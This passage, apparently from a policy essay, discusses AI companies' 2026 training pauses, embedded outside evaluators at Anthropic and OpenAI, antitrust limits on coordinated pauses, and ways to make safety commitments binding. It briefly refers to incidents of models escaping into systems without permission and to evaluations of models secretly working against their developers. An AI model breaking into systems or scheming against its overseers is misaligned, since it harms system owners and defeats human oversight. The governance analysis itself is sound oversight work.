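Most of the pauses also began with an accident, while frontier safety policies focus mostly on capabilities. After reviewing its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of such severe misbehaviour. A company that planned to pause only after a bad test result would not have paused. Its plan also needs a trigger for accidents, such as stopping all similar runs whenever a model enters a system without the owner's permission.

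### Letting outsiders in

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development of advanced models and for coordination between companies and between countries. He also pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic without waiting for anyone else. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Altman quickly endorsed the idea and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

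This was a sensible way to begin conditional cooperation. Admitting an evaluator burdens a company far less than pausing, and the evaluator can supply good evidence about a rival's safeguards, which is what a company in an assurance game most needs. Whether it can do so depends on what it is allowed to see and report.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not meet that standard.

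Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its analysis, and can request redactions only for narrow categories of information agreed beforehand.

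OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
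- Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused. None of the four evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

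Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, cautious employees have a new reason to say little. This matters because interviews are one of the main things an embedded evaluator can do that an ordinary tester cannot.

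Even an evaluator with full access would have limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to use tests to learn much about how a model will behave in other settings. This is a good reason to let evaluators examine records of real use and past accidents, as METR had asked to do at OpenAI.

METR now has agreements with both companies, so in principle it could tell each whether the other was keeping its promises. It can't do so yet, because its first assignment at OpenAI covers a single training run.

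### Could rivals agree to slow down together?

Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. US antitrust law makes a coordinated pause hard to arrange. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

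Danger to the public may not be a defence either. An engineers' association once argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, so customers who proved that a pause had cost them $500 million could collect $1.5 billion.

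In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pauses. There is little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the companies sign a pact. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

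The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Anthropic's published promise to match its rivals' safeguards is probably legally safer because Anthropic made it alone. A promise to delay in step with them is closer to an illegal agreement.

Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which are already consulting on how competitors may work together, could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it automatically. Or Congress could require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it to cover ordinary collusion. Until the law changes, a company should assume that it can pause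 alone and share safety findings but needs legal advice before discussing anyone's release dates.

### Is a company's plan just another promise?

A company can drop its own contingency plan as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It can make the plan harder to drop by giving someone else the power to enforce it, and several ways to do this already exist.

One of the simplest ways for a large developer to bind itself is to put its triggers and its conditions for resuming in the safety framework that California's law requires it to follow. The developer could later rewrite them, though.

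OpenAI is also bound by commitments about safety and security decisions that state attorneys general obtained when it restructured. Its nonprofit parent kept full control in that narrow area, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in. Such commitments are stronger than a policy that management can rewrite, provided the attorneys general are willing to enforce them.

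Corporate form is a weaker constraint. As Dubach explains in *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Directors who considered that benefit and released the model anyway might well have met their legal duty. Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public reportedly covers "existential risks to humanity", but such warnings mainly protect the company from lawsuits and do not oblige it to act on the risks.

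Contracts can be more precise. METR's right to publish over Anthropic's objections is a small example. Mengesha proposes forfeitable bonds, which would go further. Suppose a company posts a bond with an outside body that would catch a broken promise 80 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, an ordinary four-week delay put $154 million in profit at stake, so the bond would have to exceed about $193 million to outweigh it. In the close race, where $1.15 billion was at stake, the bond would have to exceed about $1.4 billion. Few companies would volunteer to post that much, so a bond is more likely to hold a company to small sacrifices than to large ones.

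Amodei has argued for stronger measures than any of these. The Decoder reports that he wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks.

### Does restraint hand the lead to the less careful?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause largely because it feared losing the lead to less careful rivals, and there is some evidence for this worry. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

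How far a company falls behind depends heavily on how long it stops. METR estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If a company stopped completely for two weeks while its rivals kept to that trend, the rivals' models would handle tasks about 8 per cent longer than before. After six months, the tasks would be nearly three times as long. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a strong argument against the long pause that campaigners wanted, but a weak one against the short pauses of 2026, which also left much of the companies' work running.

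OpenAI reported that those pauses brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Still, they show that a leading company can stop some of its most important training without a law or a formal agreement, though it might not do so for long or without an embarrassing accident to prompt it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the same summer, but probably more because they had similar accidents than because they trusted each other.

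The argument is also too convenient. Felstead notes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If all six signatories of the accord thought they were the most careful, at least five would be wrong. A company that relies on this argument should be willing to let an outside evaluator compare its safeguards with its rivals'.

A company could also plan separately for short and long pauses. It might promise to stop the affected kind of training for up to two weeks after any serious escape, whatever its competitors were doing, and to restart only after an outside evaluator had checked the repairs. Only a longer pause would depend on what its competitors did.
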